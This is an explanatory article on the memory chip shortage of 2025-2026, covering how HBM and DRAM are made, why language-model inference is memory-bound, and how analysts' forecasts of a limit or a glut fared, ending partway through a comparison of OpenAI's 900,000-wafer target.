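# Memory chip shortages from AI demand and the forecasts that they would limit the AI buildout

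## Memory chips in AI systems and how they are made

Memory chips hold the data that a computer is working on or keeping for later. From autumn 2025 they became scarce worldwide and much more expensive, because the companies building data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) bought so many of them. Makers of phones, laptops, games consoles and cars had to compete for what was left. *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates that put data centres' share of all memory chips produced in 2026 at 50% to 70%.

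Analysts, executives and researchers predicted that the memory shortage would limit how many AI chips the industry could make, and so slow the growth of AI. Others had expected a glut, because memory makers have overbuilt several times before. Both predictions depend on how AI systems use memory and how slowly factories can start making more of it.

### DRAM, NAND flash and HBM

Nearly every computer, phone and server uses DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) as its working memory. A DRAM chip stores each bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second, and it loses its contents when the power goes off. New PCs and servers mostly use a generation of DRAM called DDR5. NAND flash, the memory in solid-state drives, traps its charge behind an insulator and keeps it for years without power, but it is much slower to read than DRAM and wears out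 with repeated writing.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is also DRAM, but the manufacturer stacks the dies (single chips cut from a disc of silicon) on top of one another. The stack sits right beside an accelerator, a chip for training or running AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. This design is meant to increase bandwidth, the amount of data that can move between memory and processor each second. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives ballpark figures for typical parts. The last column below is calculated from those figures by division.

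| Part | Capacity | Read bandwidth | Time to read all of it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 0.03 seconds |
| One DDR5 module | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 1.3 seconds |
| One flash card | 4,096 GB | 4 GB/s | 17 minutes |

A server would need 32 of those DDR5 modules to match the bandwidth of one HBM4 stack.

### Building a stack and joining it to an accelerator

Factories print hundreds of memory chips, or dies, at once on a silicon disc called a wafer, and the industry measures its capacity in wafers per month. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how a production line changes when it switches from ordinary DRAM to HBM. Etching machines cut narrow holes through the silicon, and other machines fill the holes with metal to make vertical wires called through-silicon vias. Grinders then thin the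 wafer from the back until the ends of the vias show. Finally, the wafer gets tiny metal bumps on both faces so each die can connect to the ones above and below it.

Manufacturers stack eight or twelve of these dies on a base die that holds control circuits. Micron and Samsung press them on with heat, one layer at a time, while SK hynix joins the whole stack in a single heating step, which is quicker. One bad joint can ruin the whole stack. If each joint succeeds 99% of the time, all eight joints succeed about 92% of the time, and all twelve about 89%. Patel and colleagues offer this calculation as a simplification. Tall stacks do worse in practice because a slight tilt that is harmless over a few layers can add up to a defect higher in the stack.

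An HBM stack gets its high bandwidth from the number of its wires rather than the speed of each one. More than a thousand wires connect an HBM3E stack to its processor, and HBM4 has twice as many data pins. An ordinary circuit board cannot hold wiring that dense, so the processor and its stacks sit together on an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring. This assembly step is called advanced packaging. The Taiwanese company TSMC does most of it, using a process called CoWoS, and also fabricates nearly all the leading AI processors. According to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, Nvidia's H100 has six HBM stacks around one GPU die, though most versions ship with five of them switched on. Nvidia says the later Blackwell Ultra has 288 GB of HBM with a total bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second.

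HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. HBM makers ship finished stacks to TSMC for packaging, the last step in making an accelerator. The number of accelerators TSMC can finish is limited by whichever input is in shortest supply: processor dies, HBM stacks or packaging capacity. If it has dies and packaging capacity for 1.5 million accelerators but HBM stacks for 1 million, it can finish only 1 million, and more dies would not help. Much of the argument over the AI buildout is about which input was the binding constraint at a given time.

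### Why language models read so much memory

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The accelerator first processes the whole prompt in parallel. In this phase, called prefill, it uses each number it fetches from memory for many tokens at once, and its speed is usually limited by arithmetic. It then generates the answer one token at a time, in a phase called decoding. For every new token, it has to read the model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed in training, from HBM again. It also reads the KV cache, a record of earlier text kept in memory while the model writes an answer, and adds an entry for the new token.

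Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, reduces the simplest case, one chip and short texts, to a formula. Let a model have N weights of p bytes each. Let B be the memory bandwidth, C the number of arithmetic operations the processor can do in a second, and b the number of users whose requests the chip handles together. Then:

time per token = the larger of (p × N) ÷ B and (2 × N × b) ÷ C

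The first term is the time to read the weights and the second is the time to do the arithmetic. Take a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each, or 70 GB, on a chip with 8 terabytes a second of bandwidth. One read takes 8.75 milliseconds, so the chip can read the weights at most about 114 times a second. If each read yields one token, no user gets more than 114 tokens a second, and a processor ten times as fast would not raise that limit. *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026) uses weights of two bytes each, so the model takes up 140 GB. On this chip, that lowers the limit to about 57 tokens a second.

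The arithmetic takes far less time than reading the weights. Nvidia quotes 15 quadrillion operations a second for Blackwell Ultra with 4-bit numbers. At that precision, the same model takes up 35 GB and one read takes about 4.4 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes about a hundredth of a millisecond. The processor could do the arithmetic for about 470 users in the time it takes to read the weights once. Operators therefore batch requests so that one read serves every user in the batch. Larger batches lower the cost per token until the arithmetic takes as long as the read.

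Batching does not reduce memory traffic from the KV cache, however, because each request has its own cache (*Exploring the Potential of Ultra-Low-Bit Inference on LLM Accelerators*, 2026). This traffic therefore grows with both the number of users and the length of their texts. In *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Patel and Singh (2026) calculate that the cache for Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights takes up 1.3 GB for a text of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB for one of 128,000.

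With those figures, weights stored at one byte each leave 218 GB free on the 288 GB chip, enough for roughly 160 users with short texts or five with long ones. Either way the memory is full, and at 8 terabytes a second the chip can read all of it about 28 times a second. Each read produces one token per conversation, so the ceiling is around 4,500 tokens a second in total for the 160 short conversations and 140 for the five long ones. The same hardware can therefore produce about 30 times as many tokens with short texts as with long ones, which explains much of why demand for memory rose as people began to give models whole books and code repositories.

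DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, has 670 GB of weights but needs only about 1 GB of KV cache per user at 32,000 tokens, according to *BOOST* (2026). Its designers compressed the cache heavily and used a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only a small part of the weights. All the weights must still be held in memory, which takes at least three Blackwell Ultra chips.

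These results are upper limits, and real systems can fall well short of them. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports tests of small models, with 7 to 8 billion weights, serving a single user. Nvidia's L4 reached about 81% of its peak memory bandwidth, while the much faster H100 reached 27%. For that kind of work, adding bandwidth increases speed much less than the formula predicts. The result does not apply directly to data centres, which run larger models for many users at once, but it is a good reason not to judge performance by bandwidth alone.

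Processor speed has also long been growing faster than memory bandwidth. Ma and Patterson report that between 2012 and 2022, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. Two start-ups, Cerebras and Groq, tried to avoid this problem by filling their processors with SRAM, a very fast memory on the processor die. SRAM takes up so much area that large language models soon outgrew it, and both companies later had to add external DRAM. Increasing HBM capacity has not solved the problem for long either. Patel and colleagues argue that developers respond to each increase with larger models and longer texts until the memory is full again.

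### How HBM takes wafers from ordinary DRAM

HBM is made in the same factories and on the same kind of wafer as ordinary DRAM, but each wafer produces far fewer bits. The best-known figure from memory makers appears in Micron's *Fiscal Q3 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024), which state that, across the industry, HBM3E takes about three times as many wafers as DDR5 to produce the same number of bits with the same generation of manufacturing process. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) repeat the three-to-one ratio and add that it increases with future generations of HBM. By June 2026, a Micron executive was putting the ratio above three to one, according to a summary by S&P Global (2026).

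Suppose a factory moves 100 wafers from DDR5 to HBM, which needs three times as many wafers per bit. DDR5 supply falls by the output of all 100 wafers, but the HBM made from them holds only as many bits as 33 wafers of DDR5. World memory supply therefore falls by 67 wafers' worth of DDR5 bits, even though every machine is still running. At a ratio of four to one, the loss would be 75 wafers' worth.

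The 288 GB of HBM in one Blackwell Ultra accelerator takes up wafer capacity that could have produced about 864 GB of DDR5, enough for 54 laptops with 16 GB each.

Part of the gap arises because the vias take up space on every die. Patel and colleagues give densities of 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre for an SK hynix DDR4 die and 0.16 for an SK hynix HBM3 die, a difference that alone would make the ratio a little under two. Dies and stacks that fail probably account for most of the rest, although these two products are older than the ones Micron compares. Low yields at one company therefore reduce supply across the whole market, and Patel and colleagues find it ironic that Samsung's trouble with HBM helped to raise DRAM prices in general.

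Makers accept the loss of bits because HBM sells for much more. Converting a line to HBM takes time because it requires extra tools for the vias and bumps, so the industry often states HBM capacity as the number of wafers on which it can make vias.

### Who makes memory and how it is priced

Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the world's DRAM. CSIS puts their joint share of global memory supply at 95%. Their position in HBM is even stronger. *High Bandwidth Memory*, a RAND primer by Freed, Pilz and colleagues (2026), finds that no other company produces HBM at a globally competitive scale and that production depends on a handful of facilities in East Asia. China's CXMT is the fourth-largest DRAM maker. NAND flash has more suppliers, including Kioxia, SanDisk and China's YMTC.

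These companies sell ordinary DRAM at two kinds of price. Large buyers, such as PC manufacturers and cloud companies, negotiate a contract price for regular deliveries, usually each quarter. Buyers who need chips immediately pay the spot price, mostly to distributors and traders. The spot market handles a small part of the volume and its prices change daily, so spot prices can show a shortage early but can also exaggerate it.

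HBM prices are negotiated less often, in annual rounds. By December 2025, Micron had settled price and volume for all the HBM it would make in 2026. A sudden shortage therefore affects spot prices first, then the next quarter's contract prices, and HBM prices only at the next annual round. Some buyers want more certainty and sign a long-term agreement, a supply contract that runs for several years and often includes prepayment or a duty to buy. In older documents, the term can refer to shorter contracts. When Micron reported in June 2024 that customers were hurrying to secure "long-term agreements", it meant agreements for 2025.

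### Why supply responds slowly

When prices are high, memory makers have some quick ways to increase supply, such as running their lines harder or moving them to a newer process that fits more bits on each wafer. But moving to a newer process has become less effective. Ma and Patterson report that the largest DRAM dies used to quadruple in capacity every three to six years, but that the latest quadrupling, from the 8-gigabit dies of 2014, will take more than ten years.

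The remaining option is to build new factories. A company has to get permits, put up the building and fit out the cleanroom, the dust-free hall where chips are made. It must order machines from suppliers that may have long queues, install them, and then tune the process until enough of the dies work. Customers then test the product before they buy in volume. Mike Howard of the analysis firm TechInsights says in a talk abstract for the trade body SEMI that tool deliveries, line conversions and new factories all take years. In December 2025, Micron expected to break ground on a New York site early in 2026 and to get output from it in 2030 or later. The company also warned that cleanrooms were taking longer to build than before, across regions.

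### Shortage and glut

The delay largely explains why memory prices swing so sharply. DRAM from one maker is much like DRAM from another, so sellers compete mainly on price. Most of a factory's cost is already spent by the time it opens, so its owner does better to keep it running at low prices than to leave it idle. When prices are high, the makers all expand at once, but their new capacity arrives years later. If demand has weakened by then, prices collapse and investment stops, which leaves the industry short of capacity again when demand recovers.

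*From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* traces such booms and busts back to the internet expansion of the 1990s. The cycle before the pandemic was typical. From 2016, smartphones and cloud servers needed more DRAM than manufacturers could supply, and prices climbed until 2018. Micron's free cash flow in the last quarter of its 2018 fiscal year set a record that stood until late 2025. Customers then drew on their stockpiles, new capacity came online, and prices fell through 2019.

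The next slump was worse. During the pandemic people bought unusual numbers of computers and phones, and manufacturers stocked up on chips. In 2022 device sales fell while warehouses were still full. In June 2024 Micron reported revenue of $6.8 billion for its third fiscal quarter, up 82% from a year earlier, and an operating margin of 14%, up 53 percentage points. These figures imply that a year earlier, at the bottom of the slump, its revenue was about $3.7 billion and its operating margin was minus 39%. Micron also had to write down the value of chips it could not sell at cost. Micron and SK hynix began to cut production in late 2022. Samsung, the largest of the three, waited until April 2023.

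The cuts helped prices recover, but they left the industry with less capacity just as spending on AI began to grow rapidly. In June 2024, Micron still expected its wafer capacity for both DRAM and NAND to end the fiscal year more than 10% below its 2022 peak. It invested about $8 billion that year and promised shareholders continued "discipline" on supply. By December 2025, it planned to invest $20 billion in the fiscal year then under way.

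Observers disagree about how much producers' choices contributed to the later shortage. IDC (2026), a market research firm, names AI demand as the main cause but also cites deliberate restraint by producers, who put profit ahead of volume. Micron has pointed to the lack of cleanroom space. Both explanations could fit the timeline, because restraint in 2023 and 2024 meant that few new cleanrooms were ready in 2025, and by then producers could not add more quickly, even by spending more.

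Whether AI has changed the cycle is also in dispute. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* argues that memory is still cyclical but becoming less so, because most HBM is not a commodity. Advance agreements on price and volume should soften the swings while demand lasts, but the wafer ratio has the opposite effect. If accelerator makers cut their orders sharply, 100 wafers moved from HBM back to DDR5 would yield three times as many bits, all of them for the ordinary market, without any new factories.

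## 2023 to summer 2025: early warnings of an HBM limit and forecasts of a glut

HBM ran short well before ordinary memory did. In September 2023 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said supply limits on AI chips would take about 18 months to ease (Lim, 2024, *AI boom still running hot*). A month later SK hynix announced that customers had booked all the HBM3 and HBM3E it could make in 2024. Its most advanced product had sold out during a slump, when the company had just reported an operating loss of 1.79 trillion won for the quarter (Tsai and Lin, *SK Hynix 2024 HBM3/3E capacities completely snapped up*). Samsung planned to supply 2.5 times as much HBM in 2024 as in 2023, and by 31 October it had agreed the deliveries with customers (The Asia Business Daily, *Samsung Semiconductor to Increase HBM Supply Next Year*).

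### Orders for 2025 and 2026

In 2024 customers booked HBM further ahead. By March, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024), the company had sold all its HBM for that year and allocated nearly all of its 2025 supply. On 2 May SK hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said the company had sold out for 2024 and almost sold out for 2025. By late June Micron had sold all its HBM for both years and set most of the 2025 prices.

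Being sold out is weaker evidence of a shortage than it sounds. In KED Global's *SK Hynix's HBM chip orders fully booked; 12-layer HBM3E in Q3* (2024), Kwak said that SK hynix consulted customers about volumes and specifications and expanded its capacity to match, which he gave as a reason not to fear a glut. But a company that builds only what customers have ordered will always be sold out, so being sold out does not show how much more they would have bought.

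In October 2024, SK hynix said that demand for HBM3E was growing faster than it had expected and that it could not meet all the orders beyond its original plan, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix "Reducing Legacy Processes and Focusing on HBM3E"*. The company was moving its older HBM3 and DDR4 lines to newer processes to make more of it.

In March 2025 Micron's HBM was again sold out for the calendar year, as Reuters' *Micron forecasts upbeat quarterly revenue on strong AI memory chip demand* reported. SK hynix had sold its 2025 output too, and Kwak told shareholders he wanted to settle all volumes for 2026 by the end of June. Some investors worried that cheap Chinese models such as DeepSeek's would reduce the need for HBM. Kwak expected them to increase it over the medium to long term, according to KED Global's *SK Hynix aims to lock in all 2026 HBM orders by mid-2025* (2025).

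Micron, unlike its Korean rivals, also warned about ordinary memory. In both March and June 2024 it said that the wafers used for HBM would help to keep DRAM supply tight in every market, including PCs and phones. It also said that its new Idaho plant would add no meaningful supply until fiscal 2027, and its New York plant none until fiscal 2028 or later, a date that later slipped. On this timetable, a jump in demand in 2025 or 2026 would come before the new American factories could help meet it.

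Readers had reason to discount the warning, because Micron was negotiating prices with customers who would read it and promising shareholders that it would restrain supply. Micron also did not foresee a surge in demand. It expected demand for DRAM, measured in bits, to grow by a mid-teens percentage each year over the medium term.

### Two long-range estimates of computing capacity

Two studies in late summer 2024 examined whether the industry could make enough AI chips for the rest of the decade. The better known is Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in August. The computation used to train the largest models had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest training run in 2030 would need about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's.

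An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI estimated that the run would need 16 million H100s working at 40% of that speed for six months. If one company could get at most a fifth of world production, the world would have to make chips with the computing capacity of nearly 100 million H100s. Nvidia was forecast to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024.

Epoch AI started its estimate of supply from packaging and HBM, which it named as the two constraints on production at the time. TSMC was raising its CoWoS packaging capacity from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 34,000 a year later, and it planned further growth of 60% a year through 2026. HBM output was set to double or triple in 2024. For later years, Epoch AI used an analyst firm's forecast of 45% annual growth in HBM volume and SK hynix's figure of 60% annual growth in demand, which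 probably referred to revenue. From these figures and sales forecasts by TSMC and the chip designer AMD, Epoch AI assumed that production of GPU dies would grow by 30% to 100% a year, which over six years would multiply output by anywhere from about five to 64.

Epoch AI then checked that there would be enough wafers for the processors. It estimated production of the most advanced wafers at 100,000 to 330,000 a month, growing by 5% to 20% a year, which gives 10 to 37 million wafers in total by 2030. About a fifth would go to data-centre GPUs. One wafer yields around 28 working dies the size of an H100, so these wafers would yield roughly 56 to 207 million dies. Each die of a later design would count as several H100s.

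To get from the world's chips to one training run, Epoch AI assumed that a single company would own 10% to 40% of them, use about 80% of its share for training, and train for two to nine months. In the median case the run could use 100 million H100-equivalents and reach 9 × 10²⁹ operations, which is a little over four months of work at 40% of peak speed. The full range was 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI made similar estimates for three other possible limits:

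| Possible limit | Largest training run by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Electric power, with data centres spread across the US | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within the computation itself | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations was likely to be possible and that power would probably be the first limit, followed by chips. It forecast that memory and packaging would grow fast enough for electricity to be the tighter constraint in 2030, although the study is often read as an early warning about HBM.

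The near-term part held up. Epoch AI later found that the four largest designers of AI chips had used over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor dies. The estimate for 2030 cannot be checked yet. Its weak point is memory, because the calculation uses processor wafers and includes HBM only as a growth rate. Epoch AI did note that much of the growth in HBM in 2024 came from converting ordinary DRAM capacity. Such conversion becomes more expensive as other DRAM buyers start to run short.

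The other study, *GenAI's Impact on Computing Power*, came from the BCG Henderson Institute, a consulting firm's think tank. Azhar, Candelon and colleagues (2024) set out to show that fears of a shortage were exaggerated, and combined deliberately high assumptions about demand with moderate ones about supply. They assumed that by 2028, 30% of large businesses and 20% of small and medium-sized ones would make substantial use of generative AI. Each employee in those businesses would type or receive 10,000 tokens a day at first, rising by 60% a year. Each would also have one automated "agentic" workflow, using 500,000 tokens a day in 2025 and 2 million by 2028, on models with about 3 trillion active weights.

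These figures were high for 2024. At two operations per weight for each token, one employee's agent would need 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, enough to keep an H100 running at half its peak speed for more than three hours.

Azhar and colleagues based their supply estimate on the 3.8 million data-centre GPUs that Nvidia shipped in 2023. For growth to the end of 2025, they used SemiAnalysis estimates, which allowed for limits on CoWoS and HBM, and they then assumed growth of 60% a year through 2028. They concluded that running generative AI models would take up only about 34% of the available capacity in 2028. (Their published totals, about 2 × 10³⁰ operations of demand and 4 × 10³⁰ of supply, imply about half, presumably because they are heavily rounded.) They thought energy was the more likely limit and advised businesses to prepare for much cheaper computing.

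The 34% covers only the use of models, not their training. Epoch AI had assumed that a leading company would spend about 80% of its computing capacity on training. If the whole industry did that, the remaining 20% would not meet the demand in the BCG model, and the surplus would become a shortage.

Measuring capacity in arithmetic operations also hides memory limits. When a chip is generating answers, its speed usually depends on how fast its HBM can supply data, so there can be plenty of arithmetic capacity but too little memory to use it. Azhar and colleagues allowed for this only by assuming that chips run at half their peak speed. They also expected more of the work to move to laptops and phones, which would do little to reduce demand for memory. In March 2024 Micron expected PCs built for AI to carry 40% to 80% more DRAM than average PCs, and AI phones to carry 50% to 100% more than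 flagship phones without AI.

The forecast runs to 2028, so the percentage may still turn out to be right. But it wrongly assumed that component limits would matter only until 2025, after which supply could follow a smooth trend. In late 2025 the shortage spread from HBM to the rest of the memory market.

### Forecasts of falling prices

Investment banks focused more narrowly on memory prices over the next year or two. In a note called "Winter Looms", published on 15 September 2024, Morgan Stanley lowered its rating of SK hynix by two steps and cut its share price target from 260,000 won to 120,000. When the Korean market reopened after a holiday, the shares fell as much as 11% before closing down 6%, according to KED Global's *SK Hynix shares nosedive after Morgan Stanley downgrade* (2024).

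Morgan Stanley based the note's argument on the price cycle. It believed that growth in the memory business would peak in the last quarter of 2024, and that ordinary DRAM would then decline through 2026 because people were buying few PCs and phones. "Our peak cycle signposts are flashing red now," it wrote, as quoted in Daum's *Samsung, SK hynix shares fall after Morgan Stanley warns*. It expected HBM supply to more than double in 2025 as Samsung joined SK hynix and Micron in supplying Nvidia. It also expected growth in AI investment by ten large technology companies to drop from 52% in 2024 to 8% in 2025.

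TrendForce (2024), a market research firm, repeated a Korean newspaper's figures for 2024, which put HBM supply at 250 billion gigabits and demand at 150 billion, a surplus of 67%. The absolute figures cannot be right, because at about $12 a gigabyte, 250 billion gigabits would be worth over $370 billion, roughly ten times the whole HBM market of 2025. Korean counts large numbers in units of a hundred million, and the translation probably inflated both figures by a factor of ten. Such an error would not change the ratio of supply to demand.

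Other analysts objected at once. Hwang Min-seong of Samsung Securities said that SK hynix would make only what customers had already contracted for. He also asked why Nvidia would seek extra supply from Samsung if a glut were coming, but a large buyer may want another supplier simply to bring prices down. Critics had a stronger point in noting that Morgan Stanley was also recommending Nvidia and TSMC. Nvidia cannot sell more accelerators without buying more HBM, so whether a glut occurred depended almost entirely on how fast HBM supply grew. The brokerage Shinyoung forecast that demand for HBM would exceed supply by about 16% in 2025 (Shim and Bae, 2024, *Analysts rebut Morgan Stanley's chip winter view; oversupply unlikely*).

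The consultancy Bain also warned of AI chip shortages that month, though it forecast demand cautiously. According to Hwang and Park's *Chip winter looming*, Bain expected HBM demand in 2026 to be 60% to 65% above its 2023 level. SK hynix expected demand to grow by about that much every year.

Morgan Stanley partly retreated within six weeks, raising its price target for SK hynix again after the company reported record results in October. The bank wrote that it had been "wrong in the near term – but not the memory cycle peak", in a note quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Morgan Stanley analysts say they were wrong on SK Hynix target* (2024). It was also wrong about the peak, since SK hynix's annual revenue growth rose from 144% in the first quarter of 2024 to 257% in the second quarter of 2026.

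The note's assumptions about demand and supply were both wrong. Technology companies' AI spending grew much faster in 2025 than the 8% the note assumed. Samsung's extra supply did not arrive on time either. In July 2025, ten months after the note, its HBM3E had still not passed Nvidia's qualification tests.

That month Goldman Sachs made a milder version of the same forecast. In "HBM speed bump in 2026", published on 17 July 2025, it predicted that HBM prices would fall for the first time, by 10%, to $11.9 a gigabyte. The Korea Times' *Memory winter looms again* (2025) reports that Goldman expected supply to grow by up to 48% in 2026 and demand by 38%, which would give large customers more bargaining power. Prices could fall by 35% if Samsung delivered both 12-layer HBM3E and HBM4 to Nvidia in volume before the end of 2025. SK hynix's shares dropped 9% in a day.

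Goldman Sachs expected demand to grow more slowly because Nvidia's next accelerator, Rubin, was to carry 288 GB of HBM, the same as Blackwell Ultra. Nvidia would therefore need more memory only if it sold more chips. The bank cut its estimate of the 2026 HBM market from $51 billion to $45 billion, according to TrendForce's *HBM Prices Reportedly Face Double-digit Drop Risks in 2026* (2025). The lower figure is 25% above its estimate for 2025, about the increase that would come from selling 38% more memory at a 10% lower price.

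The surplus in this forecast was small. If supply and demand balanced in 2025, supply growth of 48% and demand growth of 38% would leave about 7% too much HBM in 2026, and demand slightly above the forecast would eliminate that surplus. Cha Yong-ho of LS Securities estimated that even if Samsung entered the HBM3E market, the surplus would likely be only 3% and prices would fall 5%. TrendForce agreed that older products would get cheaper but expected the average HBM price to rise because buyers would be moving to HBM4.

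Goldman Sachs also forecast that SK hynix would make an operating profit of 37 trillion won in 2026. The company made 37.6 trillion in the first quarter alone, according to Hartware. In the second quarter its profit was up 557% on a year earlier, which works out at about 60 trillion.

These profits do not show directly how HBM prices changed, because ordinary DRAM and NAND flash had also become much more expensive. But the rise in DRAM prices also undermined Goldman Sachs's forecast, which had weighed only the supply of HBM against the demand for it. If HBM takes three times as many wafers per bit as DDR5, a wafer of HBM sold at $11.9 a gigabyte earns no more than a wafer of DDR5 sold at about $4. Once DDR5 costs more than that, a memory maker has little reason to sell HBM at $11.9, especially since HBM is harder to make.

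### Opposite readings of the same facts

Forecasters mostly agreed on the facts in 2024 but interpreted them differently. Micron reported in June that PC and phone makers were building up stocks because they expected higher prices and tight supply, and it presented this as a sign of strong demand. To an analyst who remembered 2018 and 2022, customers stockpiling in a rising market usually meant that prices would soon fall.

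Analysts also disagreed about what Samsung's efforts to sell HBM to Nvidia meant. Those who expected AI spending to continue took them as a sign that Nvidia could not get enough from two suppliers. Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs thought a third producer was bringing new capacity into a profitable market, as had happened in earlier memory booms. This cyclical view failed because it treated AI spending as one more source of demand that would soon level off, but it was reasonable, since it had been right repeatedly and PC and phone sales were weak.

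Epoch AI and Azhar and colleagues both expected very large growth in the use of computing, but they thought energy was more likely than memory to limit it, because they extrapolated supply as well as demand.

The forecast closest to later events came in September 2024, when some observers of the Korean industry said that the move to HBM and data-centre drives would leave too little capacity for commodity DRAM and NAND flash. They were right about the mechanism, but they expected the extra demand to come from AI PCs and phones, which accounted for only part of it. Morgan Stanley dismissed such arguments as "just statements of likelihood", according to KED Global.

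There was still little sign of a wider shortage in the summer of 2025. SK hynix had missed its target of settling 2026 HBM volumes by the end of June. On 24 July it said talks with its main customer, which analysts took to be Nvidia, were going as planned, according to Reuters' *Nvidia supplier SK Hynix to boost spending on AI chips* (2025). Six days later TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) noted growing pressure from server DDR5 stocks and warned that DRAM prices might fall.

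## Autumn 2025: how the shortage began

In early September 2025 the NAND flash maker SanDisk raised its prices by 10%, and within two weeks Micron raised its own by 30%, according to Burch's *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (2026). At the time, the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, were drawing up their data-centre budgets for 2026 and beyond.

Memory makers had little stock to sell. In late 2024 DRAM suppliers held 13 to 17 weeks of stock. By July 2025 they held three to eight weeks, and by October two to four, according to TrendForce figures in Reuters' *The AI frenzy is driving a new global supply chain crisis*. Most of the decline came before prices rose and before TrendForce warned of excess server memory at the end of July. That excess may have been in customers' warehouses rather than the makers'.

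### Price rises from October to December

In October SK hynix said it had sold all the chips it would make in 2026. Its earlier announcements of this kind had covered HBM, but this one also covered ordinary memory. Samsung said it had found customers for its 2026 HBM.

The same month, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta placed open-ended orders with Micron. Two people briefed on the talks told Reuters that the companies would take as much memory as Micron could deliver, whatever the price. The Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent sent executives to Samsung and SK hynix to ask for a larger share of their supply.

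Samsung usually announces contract prices every month, but it withheld them in October. In November it charged up to 60% more than in September. The table shows its contract prices for DDR5 modules, which the chip distributor Fusion Worldwide gave to Reuters. Tuoi Tre News also carried the Reuters story, as *Samsung hikes memory chip prices by up to 60% as shortage worsens* (2025). The September prices for the smallest and largest modules are calculated from the reported rise of about 50%.

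| DDR5 module | September 2025 | November 2025 | November price per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 GB | about $90 | $135 | $8.40 |
| 32 GB | $149 | $239 | $7.50 |
| 128 GB | about $800 | $1,194 | $9.30 |

TrendForce expected Samsung's contract prices to rise by 40% to 50% over the whole quarter, compared with an industry average of 30%. Counterpoint, another market research firm, also forecast a 30% rise for the quarter and thought prices could rise another 20% in early 2026, for a total increase of 56%.

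At these prices, ordinary DRAM probably earned more per wafer than HBM. At the HBM price Goldman Sachs had forecast for 2026, DDR5 would earn more per wafer if it sold for more than about $4 a gigabyte. The 32 GB module cost $4.70 a gigabyte in September and $7.50 in November, though the comparison is rough because a module's price includes its circuit board and assembly. Jeff Kim of KB Securities said Samsung's slow move into HBM now gave it more power over prices than its rivals had.

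Buyers without contracts had a harder time. Quotes from traders in Shenzhen used to hold for a month, but by the end of November they expired daily and sometimes hourly. In Akihabara, Tokyo's electronics district, 32 GB of DDR5 cost about 17,000 yen in mid-October and more than 47,000 yen a few weeks later. Burch reports that by February 2026 the spot price of DDR5 had risen 600% in six months.

Hard disks, DRAM, HBM and NAND flash all ran short at the same time, which Wallace Kou, who runs the flash-controller company Silicon Motion, said had never happened before (Tech Wire Asia, 2025). SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, reported that customers were holding back orders for other chips because they could not get the memory to go with them. The phone maker Realme warned that its handsets in India might cost 20% to 30% more by June.

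In December Micron decided to close Crucial, the brand under which it had sold memory modules and drives to consumers for 29 years. The company said that the AI-driven growth of data centres had caused a surge in demand, and that leaving the consumer business would improve supply for its "larger, strategic customers". The decision shifted chips from people who build or upgrade their own computers to companies that buy in bulk, without reducing the amount of memory Micron made.

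### What OpenAI signed in Seoul

Many accounts of the shortage begin on 1 October 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Seoul to sign letters of intent with Samsung and SK hynix for Stargate, his company's programme of giant data centres. Within days, news sites reported that OpenAI would take up to 40% of the world's DRAM.

A letter of intent records what companies hope to agree later and normally does not oblige anyone to buy or deliver anything. OpenAI (2025) announced that Samsung and SK hynix planned to increase production of advanced memory, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month", where a wafer start is one wafer entering production. OpenAI did not give a price, a date for reaching the target or the quantity it would buy itself.

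Other accounts of the number differ slightly. The Korea Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix to supply chips for OpenAI’s $500 billion Stargate project* presents it as OpenAI's forecast of what Stargate would need. Samsung called it an estimate of what OpenAI's demand could eventually reach, according to TrendForce's *OpenAI Says It Is Working with Samsung on Next-Gen Chips* (2026). Reuters put it at up to 900,000 wafers a month by 2029. Kim Yong-beom, an adviser to South Korea's president, said OpenAI was "seeking to order 900,000 semiconductor wafers in 2029". Taken literally, that is 900,000 in a year, or only 75,000 a month.

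Burch adds that OpenAI was buying raw, uncut wafers, a claim that spread widely. The announcement does not support it, since OpenAI wrote only about production, and wafer starts are the usual measure of a memory factory's capacity.

### Testing the 40% claim

The claim of 40% comes from dividing 900,000 by the world's DRAM capacity. Tom's Hardware used a TechInsights figure of 2.07 million wafers a month, which gives 43%. Other comparisons show how large the target was:

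| Compared with | Wafers a month | 900,000 as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
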